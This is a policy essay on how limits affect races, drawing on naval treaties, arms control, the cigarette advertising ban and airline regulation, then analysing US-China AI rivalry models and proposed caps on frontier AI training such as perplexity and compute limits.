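Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied the chance that they had a rival. Those who were fairly sure they had a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who were fairly sure they had none. But when asked which of six precautions they would take before submitting, such as repeating key experiments, those expecting a rival scored only 3.4 percent lower. Only about a tenth of the biologists who received the survey completed it, and people may exaggerate how careful they would be. Answers from more than 8,000 scientists, most of them in other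 fields, followed the same pattern in nearly every field.

Later teams usually solved the important proteins again and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at a typical $120,000 per structure. An AI company can also fix a careless release in its next version, but it can't fix copies of the weights that the public has already downloaded.

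Nobody had limited what the genomics groups could do, but their funders had changed what they were rewarded for, and the groups were more careful on promising proteins. They also deposited structures more than a year sooner than other laboratories on average, probably in large part because they seldom wrote a paper first. The study is good evidence that racing lowers care and that a smaller prize for being first restores some of it. It can't show what happens when rivals still want the prize and a rule blocks one way of winning it.

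### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning very large warships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to cap the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers, in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. They also agreed to build no new ships of either type for ten years, with a few exceptions. The United States gave up 13 ships that it had under construction, though it finished two of them as aircraft carriers. Britain built the two battleships that the treaty allowed it, and none of the three largest navies started another until 1937.

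The treaty let a navy have as many cruisers as it liked, as long as none displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. In 1922 no navy had a cruiser that reached both limits, but ships built to them soon became standard. By April 1930, the five navies had begun building nearly 50 cruisers with 8-inch guns, including 15 for Britain and Australia, 12 for Japan and 10 for the United States. Britain, Japan and the United States had tried to limit the number of cruisers at a conference in Geneva in 1927, but gave up after six weeks.

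In 1930, eight years after the first naval treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The new treaty allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. The navies then competed on ship design. Japan built light cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest size allowed on that class, and replaced them with 8-inch guns after the treaties lapsed. The United States answered with a 15-gun light cruiser.

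The London treaty didn't count ships of 600 tons or less, so Japan also designed a torpedo boat under that limit and gave it the weapons of a larger ship. This made the boats top-heavy, and one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing about 100 of its crew. This is the clearest case here of a limit that made rivals less careful in what it didn't restrict.

Even so, the treaties saved a lot of money. US naval spending fell from about $650 million in 1921 to about $330 million in 1923, and stayed below $400 million a year until 1935. Part of that drop was ordinary postwar demobilization, and the Depression later held budgets down. But the United States did not replace the 13 ships it gave up with anything of comparable cost, and the cruisers of the late 1920s raised total spending only slightly. This restraint lasted about 12 years, until Japan gave notice in 1934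 that it would leave. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

### Missiles and warheads

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). For five years, the Interim Agreement froze launchers for long-range land-based missiles at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet, and capped submarine launchers. It did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. The United States had begun fitting its missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later.

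Measured in warheads, the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union clearly grew. From 1972 to 1979, the number of strategic warheads rose from roughly 5,700 to 9,200 in the United States and from roughly 2,500 to 5,000 in the Soviet Union. By 1990 each country had more than 10,000. Estimates vary, partly because neither country could see inside the other's missiles.

The freeze may not have caused the shift to multiple warheads. The American program to add warheads began before the agreement, and both countries would probably have added them anyway. The Interim Agreement seems to have limited a part of the race that was already ending. American negotiators also had little interest in capping multiple warheads while their country was ahead in them. That lead was worth less than it seemed, because Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads.

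The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed on the same day, worked better. It allowed each country only two missile defense sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The United States, which had once planned as many as 12 sites, opened its one site in 1975 and shut it within months. Neither side built a nationwide defense during the 30 years of the treaty, which ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. This saved both countries the cost of a race to build defenses. Negotiators had hoped that without defenses to overwhelm, both would also want fewer warheads, but that didn't happen for many years.

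The two governments limited warheads directly in 1991, 19 years after they had limited launchers. The START I treaty allowed each country 6,000 warheads on a total of 1,600 missiles and bombers.

### Cigarette advertising

Congress banned cigarette commercials on American television and radio from the start of January 1971. In 1970, manufacturers spent $217 million on these commercials, 69 percent of what they spent on advertising. Their response to the ban is unusually easy to follow because they had to report their spending to the government.

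| Millions of dollars | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television and radio | 217 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Magazines | 50 | 98 | 96 | 92 | 115 |
| Newspapers | 15 | 59 | 63 | 65 | 81 |
| Billboards and public transport | 12 | 61 | 68 | 63 | 71 |
| Direct advertising and other | 21 | 31 | 31 | 27 | 40 |
| Total | 315 | 252 | 258 | 248 | 307 |

In the first year, spending on other media rose by $152 million, which replaced 71 percent of the spending on lost commercials, and by 1974 the increase had replaced 96 percent. After inflation, though, total advertising in 1974 was still about 23 percent below its 1970 level. A broader count that includes discounts to shops and free samples was about level with 1970 by 1975 and 21 percent higher by 1976. Overall, the companies spent less for about four years and then more.

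Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, studied this recovery in advertising spending with company data that tobacco lawsuits had made public. The later journal version uses a model in which a few large firms compete over many years. It attributes 74 percent of the rise in spending after the ban to how such an industry develops over time and 26 percent to learning. The split depends on the model, but it suggests that spending can be slow to move to substitutes even when they are available from the start.

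In July 1969, a spokesman for the cigarette manufacturers told the Senate that they would stop advertising on radio and television by September 1970 if Congress exempted them from antitrust law, according to Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979). The advertisements mostly moved smokers from one brand to another, so each company needed them only because its competitors advertised too. A broker's report in 1968 had estimated that a ban would raise that year's earnings per share by 25 to more than 60 percent, depending on the company.

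Doron gives two other reasons for the industry to welcome the ban. It made entry harder for new firms, which could no longer introduce a brand on national television. It also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had to carry alongside the commercials. Cigarette sales per adult had been falling but rose by almost 4 percent between 1970 and 1973, so a rule meant to protect health may have harmed it for a while.

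Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, concluded that the ban reduced competition among manufacturers. Studies of tobacco share prices differ on whether investors expected the ban to raise profits. Any gain came partly from weaker competition, which helped the companies more than their customers.

Over the longer run, the companies competed through price. In 1996 they spent $5.1 billion on advertising and promotion, about 3.5 times the 1970 figure after adjusting for inflation. Around two thirds of it went on payments to retailers, coupons and similar offers. The industry changed in other ways over that quarter century, so the increase can't all be attributed to the ban.

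### Fixed air fares

From 1938 to 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled interstate airfares, and for most of that time airlines could not win passengers by cutting prices. They could still offer more departures, newer planes and better meals.

Suppose a flight costs $6,000 to operate in a plane with 150 seats. Competition would push the fare to about $60, at which the airline breaks even with 100 passengers. If the regulator sets the fare at $100, the airline breaks even with 60 passengers and profits from each additional one, so it adds flights to attract more. All the airlines do the same until their planes carry about 60 people each, and the extra fare revenue goes to the cost of flying more empty seats.

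In practice, the share of seats that American airlines filled fell from more than 60 percent in the mid-1950s to less than 50 percent in 1971, although a recession and the arrival of very large jets also contributed to the low point. The share was back above 60 percent by 1978, when discounts had spread and Congress ended the controls. Despite their protected fares, the airlines usually earned well below the 12 percent return on investment that the board considered fair in the 1970s.

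The board had no power over flights within one state. In the mid-1970s, a ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about half as much as one for the same distance between Chicago and Minneapolis, a route the board regulated.

Regulators could also restrict each new form of competition as it appeared. When the international airlines' association fixed fares across the Atlantic in the 1950s, some members began serving lavish meals that they called sandwiches, and in 1958 the association had to debate what counted as a sandwich. The Civil Aeronautics Board went further in 1971, when it let American, TWA and United agree to cut their flights on four long routes. The remaining flights were fuller and the airlines used less fuel and fewer crews, but travelers had fewer flights to choose from at the same high fares. The board ended the arrangement in 1975.

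### When limits brought relief

The table compares total effort before and after each limit. The judgments are rough because no case shows what rivals would have done without the limit.

| What the limit covered | Where rivals could still compete | Total effort | Over how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Cruisers, then details of design | Fell by about half, then stayed nearly level | About 12 years |
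| Missile defenses, 1972 | Missiles and warheads | Fell sharply for defenses | 30 years |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Warheads per missile | Rose, probably with or without the limit | 7 years to 1979 |
| Broadcast cigarette advertising, 1971 | Print, billboards, payments to shops | Fell by a fifth, recovered, then rose | About 5 years to recover |
| Air fares, 1938 to 1978 | Flights, planes, meals | Rose for each passenger carried | About 15 years to 1971 |

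Limits worked best where the unrestricted activity was a poor substitute for the restricted one. A cruiser could not fight a battleship, so a navy that had given up 13 battleships had no reason to spend all the savings on cruisers. Limits on cigarette commercials and fare competition between airlines worked less well, because a magazine page can sell a brand almost as well as a commercial, and an extra departure attracts passengers much as a lower fare does. The capped contests described earlier would predict this pattern.

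Limits also relieved more pressure where much of the effort only canceled out a rival's. Missile defenses would have prompted the other side to build more missiles, and cigarette commercials mostly took customers from other brands. In both cases the rivals wanted a limit, provided it bound everyone. A leader is less willing to limit effort that gives it a real advantage, which is probably why the Americans left multiple warheads out of the 1972 limits.

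Rivals could also check the limits that lasted. A battleship took three years to build and couldn't be hidden for that long, and a country that cheated would have gained nothing until the ship was finished. Japan did cheat on the weight of its cruisers, which was much harder for outsiders to see.

### How AI differs

In the short run, a limit on pretraining alone would probably resemble the broadcast ban on tobacco advertising more than the battleship treaty. Battleships took a large share of naval construction budgets, while pretraining takes only a small share of the leading AI companies' computation, if SemiAnalysis's projection holds. Tobacco companies lost the outlet for more than two thirds of their advertising and replaced most of it within a year. AI companies would need to find other uses for a much smaller share of their computation, and the same chips can do post-training or answer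 customers' questions the next day.

Over several years the comparison could reverse. If pretraining sets a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can add, as it did in experiments with small chess models, then post-training is a limited substitute for pretraining, roughly as cruisers were for battleships. Companies would get less and less from their work on it. A limit on pretraining might therefore relieve racing pressure by its third year, even if it seemed to do nothing in its first, provided that it lasted that long.

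AI is closer to the SALT case in how much outsiders can observe. Satellites could show missile silos but not the warheads inside the missiles, so negotiators limited silos. A large data center is also visible from above, but nobody can tell from outside whether its chips are pretraining a model, running reinforcement learning or serving customers. An agreement that limits only what outsiders can see would encourage companies to shift their efforts to what outsiders can't see. START I addressed the problem of hidden warheads by letting each side inspect the other's missiles, after warheads had multiplied for almost two decades.

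AI moves much faster than any of these fields. The navies took eight years to extend their limit to cruisers, and the tobacco companies took about five to return to their earlier level of spending. Public models now trail the frontier by about four months, and companies could use much of the spare capacity for inference almost at once. If negotiators left post-training out of an agreement, planning to add it at the next conference, companies would probably already be competing on it by then.

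The same speed makes a short period of relief more valuable. The broadcast ban lowered advertising for about four years, which hardly mattered to an industry that had sold cigarettes for generations. In the takeoff model, the takeoff lasts 18 months when three companies race, so a limit could cover much of that time even if rivals learned to get around it within a year.

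## Rivalry between governments

Like the naval and nuclear treaties, a common rule on AI training would have to bind governments, at least the American and the Chinese. Both want their countries' companies to do well, but they also have reasons to hurry that no company has.

Unlike a company, which loses customers when it falls behind, a government may fear for its nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites analysts who worry that advanced AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or make missile defense work. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods, but a government might act on the fear before anyone knew whether he was right. The paper also quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI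 if the alternative was falling behind.

Governments also have no regulator above them. Congress could limit how fast Google and Anthropic develop AI, and a court could fine either company for exceeding the limit. Nobody can do that to the United States and China, so an agreement between them lasts only while both prefer it to racing.

Companies reveal much about their AI systems by selling them, but an intelligence agency may never reveal anything about its own. Inspectors also can't count AI systems the way they count missiles, so each government could badly misjudge how advanced the other's systems are. Racing makes this worse because it gives both sides a reason to hide more and share less safety research.

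### If a disaster would hit both sides anyway

Two recent models of rival states disagree about whether the danger of AI would slow them down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, models a race in which the first state to deploy artificial general intelligence takes most or all of the prize. The leader and the follower expect to get

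Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of the AI, π is the probability that it is safe, D is what a disaster would cost each state, I is the cost of deploying, and S is the follower's share of the prize.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, S is zero and π is 85 percent, and a disaster would cost each state 600 (all invented numbers). The leader expects to lose 15 and the follower expects to lose 90. Each state would therefore rather go first, by a margin of 75, even though it expects a loss either way. If the disaster cost 1,200, the expected losses would be 105 and 180, and the margin would still be 75, because the disaster term is the same in both payoffs and cancels out.

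In this example, a state gains by going first whenever the AI is worth more than about 12, but it expects a net gain only above 118, and the two states together have a net gain only above 224. Tan calls the range in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This range widens as the potential disaster gets worse.

Tan argues that nuclear deterrence works differently from an AI race. A country that doesn't launch first can avoid the war, so the worse the war would be, the more reason it has to wait. But a country that holds back its own AI isn't protected if its rival's AI goes wrong.

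The danger of AI can even make governments hurry. If each government believes that its own AI would be safe 85 percent of the time and its rival's only 75 percent, the advantage of going first rises from 75 to 135. With these beliefs, a worse disaster would increase that advantage, so the governments that most fear an AI disaster have the most reason to rush.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the loser were guaranteed about 44 percent of the prize, neither state in the example would gain by going first. A state could also post a bond that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To account for all the harm, the bond would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan concedes nobody could afford. Inspections would calm both states while they were far from finishing. Near the end, inspections could show the laggard that it was about to lose and provoke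 it into deploying something unsafe.

### If caution makes AI safer

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, each of two states either pauses, which makes its AI perfectly safe, or races, which leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Two equal states each win half the time if they make the same choice, but a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time if outcomes depend fairly predictably on ability.

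With the same prize of 100 and the same disaster of 600, and nothing for the loser, each state can expect these payoffs:

| A state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50 | −55 |
| Race | −4 | −48 |

A state does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing can therefore both last, and each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the loss from the disaster were below 159, only mutual racing would last. If it were above 886, each state would pause even if its rival raced.

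A smaller advantage for the winner also helps. If the loser still got 30 percent of the benefits, the upper threshold would fall from 886 to about 590. In the example, where a disaster means a loss of 600, each state would then pause whatever the other did.

When one state is ahead, it can end up pausing while the other races, which is the outcome American opponents of a pause fear. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. If the harm from the disaster is between about 135 and 356, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Above that range, the laggard pauses too.

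### Where the models part

Tan never compares going first with an outcome in which neither state deploys. In the example, that outcome would give both states zero, which is better than losing 15 or 90. Tan leaves it out, arguing that the race is already under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate. Roussel and colleagues include it, and their model gives the same answer as Tan's when each state expects the other to race and the loss from the disaster is 600. Part of the disagreement is therefore about states' expectations, which diplomats and inspectors could change.

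The models also differ on whether one state's caution makes the world safer. In Tan's model, a state that waits cannot affect what its rival deploys. In the other model, a state that pauses still beats a racing rival 18 percent of the time, and nothing goes wrong when it does. If the possible disaster is bad enough, caution can therefore be worthwhile even for a state acting alone.

Oddly, a paused project could win nearly one race in five. Even when both states pause, one of them eventually gets the prize, so a "pause" in this model is closer to slow and careful development than to a halt. If a pause meant that nobody got the prize, a state would keep to it only if the loss from a disaster exceeded about 567, rather than 159. This makes the case for an agreement that stops development altogether weaker than the paper's title suggests.

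Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, polls and official actions such as President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Tan's evidence for the opposite conclusion is not much stronger, since the acceleration by both countries during 2024 and 2025 has many other possible explanations.

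Both models assume a single finish line. They may be a poor guide to what a government will do if its main aim is to get AI into its factories and army, because that aim has no finish line.

### What Washington wants

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", the Trump administration promised to remove regulations that slow AI development and to pursue global dominance. It also promoted adoption, blaming slow uptake by large organizations, more than a shortage of models, for holding back the benefits of AI. It told federal agencies to give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit.

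When Amodei and other executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump replied "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not to rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

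American export controls restrain AI training in China but not in the United States, though they also limit Chinese inference. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip the United States lets Chinese companies buy. On November 16, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using better chips in other countries' data centers. Its new rule requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with American headquarters, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, in Shenzhen.

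The administration has not always prioritized its lead. It loosened the controls to allow H200 sales, and Trump has suggested that Nvidia could sell China its better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

### What Beijing wants

In August 2025, China's State Council set targets for its "AI Plus" program that call for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It is unclear how officials will measure penetration. China has no matching public target for building the world's most capable model, though a 2017 plan aimed for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

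According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers concentrate on efficient models, adoption and putting AI into the rest of the economy. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* lists such uses, from factory robots to eldercare. Spending is consistent with this focus. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025. But a shortage of advanced chips would also push China toward cheaper models and practical uses, whatever its government preferred.

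Xi has asked for more cooperation than Trump has. In Shenzhen, he said that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which quotes the state news agency Xinhua. Such statements require little sacrifice from China, which trails the United States. A freeze at today's frontier would let Chinese companies catch up, and Xi has not publicly offered to limit Chinese training.

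### The dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on what the White House now calls "super intelligence", along with a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two governments would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and alert each other to serious incidents, but that neither would commit to slowing development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

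Trump and Xi met on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI without settling what superintelligence means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, which goes further than a November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

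That argument resembles the case in Tan's model in which each side trusts only its own AI. The dialogue could weaken the argument if comparing test methods showed each government how careful the other was. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Are governments competing on adoption?

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that Washington is preparing for a short race to artificial general intelligence when the real contest is a long one to spread AI through the economy. Official plans seem to support this, because both governments have published far more about using AI than about training it.

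But governments would write mostly about adoption anyway, because they run armies, hospitals and tax offices, while private companies pay for frontier training. A better test is what each government gives up when the two goals conflict.

The United States gives up sales of its best chips, which would spread American technology abroad, to protect its companies' lead. China seems to do the reverse, using weaker chips that slow its laboratories now in return for independence later. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are building their own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind". This trade is reasonable for a country that expects a long contest, but would be reckless for one that expects a rival to win everything within two years. Another possible explanation is that Beijing does not trust Washington to keep supplying chips.

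The American government appears to compete on both frontier development and adoption, with more fear about the frontier, while the Chinese government appears to compete mostly on adoption. If so, restraining training would relieve less of the pressure in Beijing than in Washington. Both governments could keep deploying existing models, and both armies could still do a lot with public near-frontier models.

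### Testing in the armed forces

If governments shifted their effort from the frontier to adoption, shorter testing could do the most harm in the military. In May 2025, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, cut about half the staff of the office that oversees independent testing of weapons, including those that use AI. In a January 2026 memo, he told the military to field the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Months later, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd.

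The United States has already used AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran (Atlantic Council, 2026). It is unclear how long the military tested those systems. The Chinese military publishes even less, although *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (Atlantic Council) lists military modernization and surveillance among Beijing's main uses for AI. Hegseth also justified the staff cuts as a way to save money and reduce bureaucracy, so rivalry with China may not explain them.

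A ban on all frontier training would make the 30-day rule matter less, since fewer new models would arrive. A limit on pretraining alone would not, because companies could keep releasing post-trained versions, and each would start a new 30-day period. The Shenzhen agreement on human involvement wouldn't lengthen testing either, and an officer who approves a target would still depend on the system that selected it.

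### The case that the frontier drives the haste

Many American officials would say this gives adoption too much weight. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026). In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first.

The best argument that the pressure comes mainly from the frontier is about time. Adoption takes years and happens largely in public, so a government that falls behind can see the problem and respond. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a rival's lead of a few months could become too large to close before anyone noticed. That fear explains why officials want to hurry, while a slow contest over adoption would only explain why they want to invest. Adoption also partly depends on the frontier, because a military that defends its networks with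 a weaker model may lose to an attacker with a stronger one. If this view is right, a common rule on training that both sides could verify would remove most of the pressure, and governments would have little reason to rush AI into military service.

The fear that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence may be mistaken. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little public evidence of such an effort. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a race almost entirely to people and companies on the American side, some of whom profit from it. But a secret program would leave little public evidence, and the leaders of some Chinese companies, including Alibaba, do talk about superintelligence.

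Fear of a secret program would also make a training restraint harder to agree on. A company might accept a rule once it could see that its rivals had stopped releasing stronger models, but a government that expects a sudden, hidden lead would want to know what was running in the other country's data centers.

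## What the proposed agreements would limit

By early December 2026, there were several designs for a common rule on frontier AI, and companies had signed only the weakest, the voluntary White House Accord. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence for now, has drafted a treaty with numerical limits. The others are essays and blog posts by people at Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project, and nobody has turned them into legal text.

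The table shows which activities each design would limit. A requirement to report or undergo an audit does not count as a limit.

| Proposal | Pretraining | Post-training | Internal deployment | Inference | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (audits only) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Amodei's waiting period | No | No | Yes, in research on later models for 60 to 90 days | No | No |
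| Amodei's tests and capability thresholds | Yes, if safety lags behind | Yes, if safety lags behind | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | No | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI's capability steps | Yes | Only through unnamed "other measurements" | No | No | No |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, above 10²⁴ operations | Yes, above 10²³ operations | No | No | No |
| AI Futures Project's shift of computation | Yes, through a smaller share of chips | Yes, through a smaller share of chips | Yes, for capability research | No, customers would get more | No |

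### Audits and permission to proceed

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to keep internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce these promises, and none of them slows a company down. An auditor might notice that a company had cut its testing, but the company would lose customers or face pressure only if someone published the finding.

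Amodei wants a law instead. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his law would cover only frontier companies. They would have to assess a new model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.

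Amodei would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. If a company finished a new model every 69 days, the time between the releases of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, a 60-day wait would leave its researchers working with an older model for 60 of every 69 days. With a 90-day wait, they could never use the newest model, and for 21 days of each cycle they would be two models behind.

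The wait would slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but companies could still train as much as they liked. They could label some capability research as safety work, or make many small improvements that each fell short of "much more capable". They could also release the new model to customers immediately.

To control the pace of development itself, Amodei prefers blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, rather than capping computation. This leaves less room for displacement, since a threshold covers capability gains from any source. But Amodei leaves the threshold values to an expert agency, and a regulator would need to predict the result of a training run to block it.

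### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal relies on a score that developers can check while pretraining is still under way. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, its logarithm, also called the loss, is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

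where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. On code from OpenAI's own software that the models had not seen in training, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects more such jumps in ability between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the right token, and 0.70 to about 50 percent.

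Pachocki wants developers to commit to a shared limit and not cross it until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would then set the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit or date.

A limit might start to matter soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's scores and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the faster rate, compared with almost three years at the slower one. Ord suspects that the bend in the trend is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the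 models on little text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is an artifact but says one possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A limit on perplexity would not capture gains from post-training because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers measure perplexity on the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. An industry limit adopted in 2023 and set just below GPT-4's score would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed almost everything else that OpenAI released until late 2025.

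That period may be a poor guide to the next one. Pretraining scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and if the chess experiments described earlier hold at larger scales, post-training will add less to a model whose pretraining is frozen. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human. That system could probably then build smarter AI without breaking the limit. They support a perplexity limit anyway, because companies that have accepted one shared limit could add others. Pachocki proposed "other measurements" alongside perplexity, but they have yet to be specified. Until they are, his limit would leave more than half of the two leading companies' computation unrestricted, if SemiAnalysis's projection for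 post-training is right.

Companies could also game the perplexity score. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model trained never to produce the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but it would be harder to judge a company that had changed its training objective for reasons of its own.

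Even honest scores are hard to compare, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. A company that splits the passage into 125 tokens would report a loss of 0.80 per token, and one that splits it into 160 would report 0.625. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set. Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, but Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

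### A cap on computation

The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any post-training run above 10²³. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be kept in monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. People could keep using existing models.

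Both caps are far below current practice. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used 66 times as much compute as the training cap allows, and Kimi K2.5, the public model that nearly matched it, used almost six times the cap. The treaty would therefore stop the leaders and also keep companies behind the frontier from catching up through pretraining. The separate limit on post-training would keep companies from using it to get around the pretraining cap, provided that inspectors add up successive runs on the same model.

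Better algorithms would weaken the caps over time. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the past rate, a model as good as Kimi K2.5 would fit under the training cap after about 19 months, and a model trained with GPT-5's methods would fit after less than four years. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it would be the hardest part to enforce, because someone can think of a better algorithm without any chips and test it on a few.

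The post-training cap would also be easier to break in secret than the training cap. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. A cluster of 16, just small enough to escape monitoring, would need at least 72 days for 10²³ operations and about two years for 10²⁴. Real runs use chips less efficiently, so both would take longer. Someone could still plausibly download the weights of a public near-frontier model and secretly finish an illegal post-training run within a year, without doing any pretraining.

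### Moving chips to customers

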